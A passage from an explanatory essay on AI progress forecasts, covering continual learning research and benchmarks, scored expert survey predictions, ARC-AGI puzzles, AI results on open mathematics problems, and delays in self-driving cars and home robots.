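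These results suggest that better training data can reduce forgetting a good deal without any new design. But a model that can no longer use half of 20 simple facts is still far from being able to learn a job. By comparison, the untrained model answered 91% of questions correctly when the fact was in its prompt, although the marking was more lenient.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces some forgetting to the part of an LLM that holds a row of parameters for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Each row helps determine when the model produces that word. If a word never appears in the new training data, each training step makes the model slightly less likely to use it. These pushes are tiny, but Adam, a standard training algorithm, rescales them into full-sized changes. Adjusting one Adam setting for this part of the network removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven of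 eight test configurations, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. The eighth was unstable. Removing about half of the forgetting, a 35-year-old problem, with a one-line change supports the experts who see continual learning as an engineering problem, although the fix applies only where the new data leaves out much of the vocabulary. Making models larger may not be enough to fix the rest, since *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting in LLMs gets worse as models grow.

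### Learning from a longer context

Models can also learn from the text in their context, without changing their weights. A model that sees three examples of a house style will usually follow that style when it writes a fourth. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, could hold about two million tokens (words or parts of words) in its context, or roughly 25 novels.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues against relying on context, but first presents the case for it. People often say that new employees take six months to become useful, so if a model's context could hold six months of experience, perhaps its weights would never have to change.

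Someone who listened or read at 150 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 125 working days would take in 9 million words, or about 12 million tokens. This is six times what Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold, and it leaves out everything else the person saw. Future models may well have room for that much, but a model has to store a record of every token, so it needs more memory as it learns. Models also tend to perform worse when the context is very long. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that this may happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than it later has to handle.

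When the context fills up, the software usually replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often reversed improvements they had worked out together because the summary left out the reasons for them. Better summaries might fix that fault, but they would help less with the saxophone or other skills people learn by practice and can't put into words.

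### Whether experience helps

Until recently there was little agreement on how to test continual learning. Parth Asawa, a PhD student at Berkeley, would bet that any three recent papers on it used almost completely different tests. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether a system does better on later tasks because of earlier ones, which is what matters to an employer.

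Their benchmark covers six kinds of work, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In one of them, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables have obscure names and inconsistent formats. A system that works out the conventions early can answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

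Each system goes through the tasks twice, once keeping its experience and once starting afresh on every question. The gain is the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scored 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, its gain would be 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%. Subtracting the score without experience keeps a model from looking like a good learner merely because it started out strong. Dividing by the room left for improvement makes learning still count on tasks where the system was already close to the maximum.

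Of the 12 combinations of model and memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with all its past work left in the context gained the most, at 25.4%. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. ACE, a system that maintains a "playbook" of lessons, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost the most to run. Results also varied greatly between tasks. Claude Code gained 65% on sales forecasting, while no system learned much from a series of medical studies.

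In Snorkel AI's talk *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa described a failure from the sales task. An agent learned that its forecast was too high and lowered it. When it learned that the new forecast was too low, it went back to the first number, where a person would have tried something in between.

The maximum in the formula is a perfect score, which people might not reach either, so 25% does not mean a quarter of human ability. The benchmark also left out systems that change their own weights, though Asawa doubted that many such systems were ready for realistic tasks. The results are still good evidence that models in early 2026 learned a little from experience, and that adding a memory system often made them worse. Several other tests of learning across tasks have appeared since 2025, according to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), so this obstacle now has the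 kind of definition that most of Cremer's limitations lacked.

### Better notes

Companies have put external memory into products, where an agent writes notes to files and reads them in later sessions. This largely avoids the certification problem because the weights stay the same. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, developers can see which session a memory came from and restore an earlier version.

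The difficulty is knowing what to write down. Anthropic tested this with the video game Pokémon Red, where players earn badges as they progress. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had filled 413 files and won one badge, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026). Sonnet once spent 17 steps in a row creating and deleting files without making a move. Claude Fable 5 had written ten files and won four badges. It recorded strategies and rules it had worked out, and left out anything it could read off the screen. Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that Anthropic described only one run per model, so the comparison is only suggestive. Fable 5 is also a much stronger model and would probably have won more badges than Sonnet even without notes.

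In May 2026 Anthropic released a further step, called dreaming, as a preview for developers. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganises the notes. A second Pokémon test shows why this might be useful. Claude had noted that a building was east of a mountain when it was to the west. Each time Claude left the building, it thought it had already passed the mountain, and it fell off the same ledge three times. During dreaming, Claude compared its notes with the full log and corrected the mistake. It then crossed the mountain in just under 2,000 steps.

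Anthropic also tried dreaming on 350,000 company documents, from which Claude built a set of linked reference pages. Accuracy rose from 13% to 48% on a test of only 25 hard questions, according to РБК-Україна's *Claude навчився "спати", як людина*. Newer models also seem to use notes better. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) reports that on the database task from Asawa and colleagues' benchmark, Sonnet 4.6 wrote down unchecked guesses, while the later Opus 5 recorded rules it had verified. Part of this obstacle is therefore falling as models improve in general. But notes have to be in words, and the model must find and reread them every time.

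### Letting the weights change

Methods for protecting old knowledge while the weights change fall into three families. Replay mixes old tasks into new training, as if the two-parameter network alternated between its two tasks. Regularisation penalises changes to parameters that earlier tasks depended on, which would keep *a* and *b* close to 5. The third family adds capacity, such as a new parameter *c* that only the second task uses. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method of this kind, trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It takes little compute and works well for small adjustments but poorly for large changes in skill.

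In 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues introduced Self-Adapting Language Models, which write training examples based on a new document and then train on them. Reinforcement learning rewards the examples that led to better performance. O'Neill and colleagues found that the form of the examples mattered a great deal, which helps explain why this could work. However, good examples of a new fact do not by themselves prevent a model from forgetting old ones. *CLaaS* describes a system that learns from feedback on its work while in use and replays past experience to limit forgetting.

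Google has been developing a series of designs in which different parts of a network learn at different speeds. The first, Titans, dates from December 2024. It places a small memory network beside the main model, and the small network updates its weights whenever something surprising happens. The latest, which Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents, adds an offline phase. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains the steps:

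1. While in use, the model holds new information in fast, temporary memory.
2. During "sleep", it stops taking input and activates unused parameters.
3. It trains those parameters to reproduce what the temporary memory holds, then clears the temporary memory.
4. It generates practice examples that mix different areas of knowledge, and trains on the most useful ones.

Google's researchers also call the last step dreaming, but it changes the weights, whereas Anthropic's dreaming only edits files. In one experiment, the model learned to translate several unfamiliar languages one after another. With ordinary training or learning from context, it forgot the earlier languages, while with the sleep method it forgot almost nothing. This is the most encouraging result for learning in the weights, because translation is a skill that requires more than reciting facts. The method is still at the research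 stage, and learning a handful of languages in sequence is a much more orderly task than months of office work.

Continual backpropagation, from Richard Sutton's group, addresses a different problem. A network that trains on one task after another can gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, because more and more of its units contribute nothing useful. The algorithm tracks how much each unit contributes and regularly resets a few of the least useful to small random values, so the network always has some units like those it started with. This would not have helped the two-parameter network, because both of its parameters were in use. Sutton nevertheless says that forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind the algorithm, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

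That confidence shouldn't count as a forecast about LLMs. Sutton and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience instead of from people, and Sutton thinks LLMs represent about a quarter of intelligence. Asawa expects notes and context to yield improvements for another year or two, but he thinks lasting progress will come from changing weights, probably in new models trained from the start to be good learners.

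### The predictions so far

Patel wrote in June 2025 that he found it hard to see how, within the next few years, AI could learn on the job as people do. He gave 2032 as his even-odds date for an AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and audience as deeply as a human editor would. He expected laboratories to release a broken early version first. In a December 2025 essay, quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he added that in 2026 laboratories would probably release something they called continual learning, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

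Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel when he appeared on the podcast in November 2025. Amodei had taken the other side that August, saying there was some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". He suggested training models specifically to learn from their context, or updating their weights while they read. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, went further and predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

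The table shows how these predictions stood in early December 2026 by two standards. The first is useful memory in products, meaning an agent works better in later sessions because of earlier ones. The second is lasting learning of new skills, as in Patel's editor example.

| Prediction | If "solved" means useful memory | If "solved" means lasting new skills |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025: not within a few years, even odds by 2032, with a broken early version first | The early version came within a year | Holding so far |
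| Amodei, August 2025: perhaps easier than it seems | Supported | Undecided, and he gave no date |
| Sutskever, November 2025: agreed with Patel | Too pessimistic if he meant this | Holding so far |
| Patel, December 2025: a release called continual learning in 2026, human level five to ten years later | Mostly right, though Anthropic sells it as memory and dreaming | Too early to judge |
| Douglas: a satisfying solution in 2026 | Arguably right | Very probably wrong |
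| Sutton: forgetting is curable | Not relevant to notes | Undecided, and he means a different kind of system |

Douglas's prediction depends most on the definition. A customer whose agent stops repeating last week's mistakes may well be satisfied. But Anthropic doesn't count changes to the weights as part of agent memory, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), and Google's sleep method has not been shown to teach a model a whole job. A laboratory could have a better method that it hasn't published. On the public evidence, Patel's forecast has been more accurate about lasting skills, but it was also easier to get right so far, since a prediction that something won't happen soon can be proved wrong in its first 18 months only if the thing happens.

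Another possibility is that general AI doesn't need continual learning in the strict sense. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from the way people learn. Coding agents give this view some support, because they now finish jobs of a day or more with fixed weights. Patel had thought that models unable to build up experience could not work as real employees. But a day is much shorter than the six months in his example, and written notes work unusually well for software.

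Patel's example could serve as a test. A company could give the same job to an AI system and a new employee for six months, then compare each one's latest work with their work from the first week. Comparing the AI with a copy that is reset every morning would show how much of its improvement came from experience. Asawa's benchmark does this over tens of tasks, and he wants to extend it to hundreds or thousands.

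Continual learning is also relevant to Conjecture's six-month limit. Khoja and Hiscott report that by October 2025 the leading AI companies were already giving the problem substantial attention and resources. More than 13 months later, models keep much better notes, but nobody has publicly shown one that learns a job the way Patel's editors did.

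## Predicted barriers that fell sooner than expected

Measuring how wrong a forecast about an obstacle was requires both a predicted date and the date the obstacle fell. For most expert opinions about obstacles, at least one of these is missing. Cremer's interviewees, for example, didn't say when they expected AI to overcome the limitations they named, so the limitations it has since overcome don't show how far off anyone was. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) complain that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. The main exceptions come from surveys in 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023, in which machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would reach particular milestones. The predicted dates in many of the 2016 forecasts have now passed.

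### How the surveys arrived at a year

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey. In May and June 2016, the survey went to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21%) responded. The questions covered HLMI and 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. At least 24 people considered each milestone. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year if it chose to.

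They turned the answers into a single year in four steps:

1. Each respondent gave three estimates. Some named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within three set periods, such as 10 years.
2. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three estimates, which gave that person's probability for every future year.
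3. They averaged everybody's curves.
4. They took the year in which the average reached 50%.

Suppose three respondents put the chance that a milestone will be feasible by 2030 at 95%, 40% and 15%. The average is 50%, so the group's forecast is 2030, although only one respondent thinks the milestone is more likely than not to be feasible by then.

The forecast also depends on the wording of the question. Levermore (2023), who scored the 2016 forecasts for the think tank Rethink Priorities, gives the example of AI composing a song good enough for the US Top 40. Respondents asked when AI would have a 50% chance of doing this typically said in 10 years. Those asked for the chance of success within 10 years typically said 27.5%, though consistent answers would have been close to 50%. Grace and colleagues combined the two versions because nobody knows which produces better forecasts.

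The method of averaging matters too. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analysed forecasts from 296 researchers, most of whom answered in 2019. It represented each person's forecast as a curve defined by two numbers, and took the median of each number instead of averaging the curves. It reports that the year by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of writing a bestseller moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the new one. Grace and colleagues had published 2049 from the same 2016 answers. Presumably the new method explains the difference, and the choice of averaging method can therefore move a distant forecast by ten years.

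### The 2016 forecasts against the outcomes

The table compares ten forecasts with what happened. Nine come from the 2016 survey, and the one about long-standing mathematical problems comes from the 2023 survey. The table follows Levermore's verdicts from February 2023, which covered all 32 of the original milestones. Later dates are judgements based on what AI systems have done in public.

| Milestone | Even odds by | Outcome | Error |
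|---|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best people | 2019 | Not reached by February 2023 | More than 3 years late |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019, when the program Pluribus beat top professionals | 1 year early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | 2022 | Not reached by February 2023 | At least 1 year late |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players, using video of the screen | 2022 | Not reached by February 2023 | At least several months late |
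| Write simple, readable Python programs | 2024 | 2021, with OpenAI's Codex | 3 years early |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | 2023, with GPT-4 | 3 years early |
| Turn a short video of a scene into a realistic one from a new angle | 2028 | Reached by February 2023 | About 5 years early, or more |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard student mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 | 25 years early |
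| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 | 2026 | 24 years early |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Arguable in 2026 | Up to 33 years early |

Forecasts for the first dozen years were fairly good. Some milestones came late and others early, but most of these errors were small enough that the wording of the question could explain them. The three mathematical forecasts were wrong by decades, which wording cannot explain. A milestone forecast for 2050 cannot be late yet, so the only errors we could have seen so far in distant forecasts are early arrivals. But an error of 25 years is still very large for a 34-year forecast.

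Levermore's count covers all 32 milestones, so it doesn't depend on a choice of examples. By February 2023 AI had reached ten of them, and the experts' probabilities implied about nine. Levermore also calculated the experts' Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected everything to take 1.2 times as long (0.25) or to come 1.2 times sooner (0.24). Levermore concluded that they had been fairly accurate.

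They were accurate about the overall pace, but knew less about which milestones would fall. Imagine a forecaster who knew only that about nine of the 32 would fall, and therefore gave every milestone a 28% chance. Ten milestones fell and 22 did not, so this forecaster's score would have been:

(10 × 0.72² + 22 × 0.28²) / 32 ≈ 0.22

That is almost as good as the experts' 0.21. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, because Levermore mostly rounded their forecasts down to 10%, 50% or 90%, which removed some of the detail. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts randomly among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, so the experts' ordering contained some information.

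By the time Levermore scored the milestones, AI had reached six of the 24 that the experts had given less than even odds of being feasible by then. These were writing Python, transcribing speech, making video from a new angle, explaining a program's moves in a game, and answering two kinds of difficult question. AI had also reached four of the eight milestones that the experts had given at least even odds. The four it had not reached were playing StarCraft, playing Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

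In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander jokes that nobody predicted the AI revolution except the 352 experts in the survey. The experts predicted roughly how many milestones AI would reach, but their list was a poor guide to which jobs would change first. Someone relying on it would have prepared for robots in clothing shops and been surprised by programs that write code.

### Later forecasts

The 2022 respondents seem to have done worse. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Levermore's analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, noticed that these respondents had placed several milestones about five years away, but ChatGPT reached them within months. They had also given a future date for at least one milestone that AI had already reached. The commenter suspected that the 2016 group had only been lucky. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024)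 also kept all the old milestones in the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, whether or not they thought AI had reached them.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published version of that work by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares 18 tasks across the surveys. For 15 of them, the later respondents gave later dates than the 2016 group had. Some may have interpreted the milestones more strictly, since a system that transcribes most speech well can still fail with a strong accent in a noisy room. Others may not have known what AI could already do. Gates found the same lack of knowledge among conference authors in 2022, and it would make a researcher's list of remaining obstacles too long and the predicted dates too late.

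Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The dates for the 32 milestones in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If respondents had based their HLMI forecasts on when they expected each obstacle to fall, the HLMI and milestone dates would probably have moved more closely together.

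Forecasts over much shorter periods have recently been too slow as well. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete with an 80% success rate. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, expected 3.5 hours. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. About 84% of the increase that experts expected by the end of the year had appeared in 18 days. METR published the result after Anthropic had built the model, so the jump looks more sudden than the underlying progress was.

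Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports a similar experience. In January 2026, its author forecast that by the end of the year AI would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time, about five times the existing record. By early March, the forecast already seemed clearly too cautious. The author had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. During the summer, as AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, the author decided this prediction had failed too, but on closer examination found the case more ambiguous.

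### Puzzles built to resist training

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles that François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced in 2019. Developers usually improve a model's score by training it on more examples of the same kind, and Chollet wanted a test where that would not help much. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for instance by filling in every closed shape. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, and the organisers keep the final test puzzles secret, so a model cannot memorise the answers. Most people can solve the puzzles without practice.

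Language models did badly for years, and GPT-4o still scored only about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computing power on each puzzle. Yoshua Bengio wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* the following month that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought such a result was out of reach.

Bengio's remark is good evidence that the result surprised well-informed people. But he did not say when he had expected it, and "out of reach" could mean three years or thirty, so we cannot calculate the error the way we can for the Putnam contest. How long the puzzles lasted is also debatable. They went unsolved for five years after Chollet published them, but for only about six months after he and Mike Knoop announced a prize of more than $1 million for solving them. A defender of Conjecture could count from the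 prize announcement and say that this barrier fell on schedule.

The organisers released a harder second set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. GPT-5 did badly on it later that year, which suggests that o3's success on the first set had not brought a general ability to handle new puzzles. GPT-5.5 then reached 85% in April 2026. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. ARC-AGI-2 nearly did so in 13 months, but that was still more than twice Conjecture's limit, and the prize money was on offer from the start.

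ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes on its moves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved the model's reasoning state between moves.

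Most of the apparent shortfall therefore came from the software around the model. People remember their own thoughts between moves, so the second harness arguably makes the comparison fairer. Hendrycks and colleagues might object that this harness makes up for a weakness in the model's own memory, as agents' notes do. Either way, a forecaster who saw only the 62.7% might have guessed that progress required another generation of models that were better at exploring new situations, when changing the harness was enough.

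### Open problems in mathematics

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers about 39 tasks, with about 250 answers for each. The task respondents expected to take longest was solving a long-standing mathematical problem "without more input from humans". The AI would choose from a list of unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Respondents gave AI even odds of doing this by 2050, 27 years after the survey. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house ten years earlier.

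*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports more optimistic forecasts on an easier question, from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving 81% or more and another quarter 30% or less. Superforecasters and members of the public gave broadly similar answers.

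On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. These equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the equations produce infinite speeds. According to *Live Science*, about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a computer-checked proof that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can happen without an outside force. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, was resolved the same month, also with the help of AI.

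Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute does not affect the panel's forecast, which required only substantial help from AI. It could matter for the 2023 milestone, which excludes further human input. But that milestone also covered other long-standing problems, and in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model had already disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. On any reasonable reading, AI reached the milestone within three years instead of the predicted 27.

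The panel's error is harder to judge, because a single surprise doesn't prove that the median expert was wrong to give a 10% chance. It does count against the most sceptical quarter of the panel, who gave no more than 10% even for 2030. The quarter who gave at least even odds by 2030 did better, through either better reasons or better luck.

A broader count suggests that the one solved problem was not a fluke. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a full year was four. At that pace, the other 68 would be solved in just over a year, though they may well be harder. AI was producing many solutions during this period, but the count includes every solution, so it does not show that AI solved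 all 32. Papers also mention some problems often because many other results depend on them and others because they are easy to explain, so the ranking measures fame as much as importance.

These results also reversed the order that researchers expected. The 2023 respondents thought AI would be able to devise and prove theorems fit for top journals in 22 years and solve a famous open problem in 27, but AI solved the famous problems first. Whether it can routinely come up with theorems worth proving is still disputed, and *Hurtling through 2026* describes running into this question when scoring a similar prediction.

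### How far the mathematics answers the doubts about original insight

Most of AISI's interviewees considered the lack of original insight a major shortcoming, but they gave no date for overcoming it, so nobody can score their view as a forecast. The results in mathematics show that AI has overcome at least part of this shortcoming.

AI's mathematical results don't seem to come mainly from computers trying enormous numbers of possibilities. That explanation is most plausible for counterexamples, since a single one can refute a conjecture and a machine can search for it. But among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. In the best-known AI counterexample of 2026, people using Anthropic's Fable model found that the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim in algebra, is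 false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao observed that anyone can check the counterexample very quickly but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

The experts might reply that originality includes deciding which questions to ask. People had posed all the famous problems that AI solved, and in many cases had spent decades explaining why they mattered and proving partial results. An AI that can find the decisive idea in a proof may still be poor at recognizing which problems are worth working on. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended research had a similar weakness. They did the engineering well but chose poor experiments.

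Ideas are also unusually easy to try out in mathematics, because agents can discard thousands of bad ones with little time or money. The mathematical results are therefore strong evidence that AI can have original ideas, but weaker evidence that it can do so in fields where ideas are slow or expensive to test.

### The argument from fallen barriers

A record like this strengthens the argument in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, which dates from 2021. The sentences on its list of fallen barriers, with pronouns that take common sense to interpret, are called Winograd schemas. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", it refers to the suitcase. The argument has four steps:

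1. People once named definite barriers to general AI.
2. Nearly all of those barriers have fallen.
3. The barriers people name today are vague.
4. Therefore no definite barrier remains, and general AI may be close.

The second step of the argument has become stronger since 2021, because two more barriers, abstract puzzles and open problems in mathematics, have fallen in ways that surprised experts. The argument still depends on several assumptions that the record does not establish.

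The argument from these fallen barriers assumes that people thought those barriers were what stood between machines and general AI. Some people probably chose Go or image recognition only to illustrate how limited machines were. A person who says that a child can't yet tie their shoes, let alone run a company, does not think that tying shoes is the last step before running a company. When machines succeed at a task chosen as an illustration, they have improved, but their success is little evidence of how much further they have to go. The argument also assumes that the fallen barriers are a fair sample of all those that people named, but this list, like Conjecture's, includes only barriers that fell.

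The barriers must also have fallen in the sense that people had in mind. The 2021 list counts StarCraft as beaten because DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the rank of Grandmaster in 2019. In 2023, Levermore judged that AI had not reached the survey's StarCraft milestone, which required a system to beat the best players while working from video of the screen. AlphaStar got its information through a special interface. Models can also pass a test while lacking part of the ability it was meant to detect. Researchers designed Winograd schemas to test common sense about the physical world, and language models now solve them easily, yet models still do little better than guessing on some tests of whether a video is physically plausible.

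The third step was more convincing in 2021 than it is now. The example then was programming that is actually good, which METR's task lengths now roughly measure. Researchers have also built tests for hallucination, visual perception and learning from experience, and current systems fall short on all of them, so sceptics now have definite obstacles to point to. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that programming went from a vague complaint to a measurable task to a largely solved one in about five years, and that the newer obstacles may follow the same course.

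The last step is the weakest, because an obstacle that is hard to state isn't necessarily easy to overcome, and there is some reason to expect it to be harder. People can state a barrier precisely when they have a reliable way to tell success from failure, which trial-and-error training also needs. A large share of the barriers on a list of clearly stated ones will therefore be the kind that present methods are best at removing. The lesson that barriers on such a list fall quickly has the least support when applied to judgement or good taste in research.

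When experts say that AI is decades away from a task with a checkable result, their forecast deserves little weight, because experts were wrong by more than twenty years about the hardest such tasks whose outcomes are now known. It is too early to say the same of forecasts about whole jobs. The 2016 respondents gave AI even odds of outperforming people at driving a truck by 2027, working in retail by 2031 and performing surgery by 2053, and none of those dates has passed.

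## Predicted barriers that lasted longer than expected

Driving is the best case for checking forecasts about the automation of a whole job, because many companies and journalists put a date on it. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) collects several predictions for 2020, none of which came true. In a 2015 headline, the *Guardian* predicted that its readers would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020. *Business Insider* expected 10 million self-driving cars on the road by that year, and in 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million within a year.

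Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI for 50 years, has tracked 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives made around 2017. According to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), the deadlines for 18 of them had passed by the end of 2025, and none of those 18 had come true, even late.

### How the pessimists did

By 2023 many people had become more pessimistic about self-driving cars. The machine-learning graduate who answered Conjecture that February wrote that estimates were now leaning towards decades. Another reader asked whether such cars weren't already on the road in a few cities. They were, but that autumn one of General Motors' Cruise cars dragged a pedestrian who had just been hit by another car, and GM suspended the service. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described sceptics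 as "ultimately validated" and quoted Brooks's warning that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might come soon.

No winter has come in the three years since. By the end of 2024, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had a taxi service in San Francisco that looked and felt driverless. Brooks had predicted in 2018 that nobody would offer one before 2032. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo was running in 15 metropolitan areas in November 2026. It was also giving more than half a million rides a week.

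Waymo's progress on freeways has been much less smooth. It began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026, after cars drove into closed work zones, and gradually resumed them from late July. On November 5, three cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

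Who was right depends on what "self-driving" means. Brooks points out that when the executives made their promises, the term meant a car that needed no human input after being told where to go. Waymo's cars call on remote staff when they get stuck. The staff don't steer, but they can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right. Companies don't publish how often this happens, but Brooks reports that many people believe it is every few miles. Waymo also pays people about $20 a time, through an app called Honk, for tasks like shutting a door that a passenger left open.

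If a taxi service with remote help counts, both sides were wrong about timing. The promises for 2020 were about four years too early, and far too large, since Waymo's recall in June 2026 covered fewer than 4,000 cars. Brooks's date was about seven years too late, and the graduate's "decades" turned out to be less than two years. If only a car that drives anywhere without help counts, the optimists are still wrong and it is too early to judge the pessimists. Brooks has done better on how fast the service would spread. His prediction that it would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028 still looks safe.

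### Robots in the home

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that he confidently expected something close to the robot of science fiction to emerge from a laboratory within 10 or 15 years. That deadline passed in 1976. Mitchell attributes such errors partly to misjudging which tasks are difficult. People see, walk and pick things up without noticing any effort, so early researchers assumed these tasks would be easy for machines and that chess and algebra would be hard. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that the reverse was closer to the truth, which is now known as Moravec's paradox.

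A modern example is folding laundry as well as a shop worker, which respondents to the 2016 survey forecast for 2022. At the start of 2026, Brooks described the grasping in robot companies' videos as painfully slow, and usually just a pinch between two fingers. Their humanoid robots ran for minutes on a battery and could not get up after a fall, and the companies planned to rely on a remote operator when they put the robots in homes. So it is doubtful that any robot could fold laundry as well as a shop worker by then, four years after the forecast date.

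In 2018, Brooks predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he reports that as of August he still knew of no such demonstration. He also had not seen a robot reliably help an elderly person with even one task, such as getting out of bed. In 2019, a carmaker and a robot company made a film of a humanoid robot carrying a parcel to a doorstep, but Brooks thought the field was not much closer to doing this for real.

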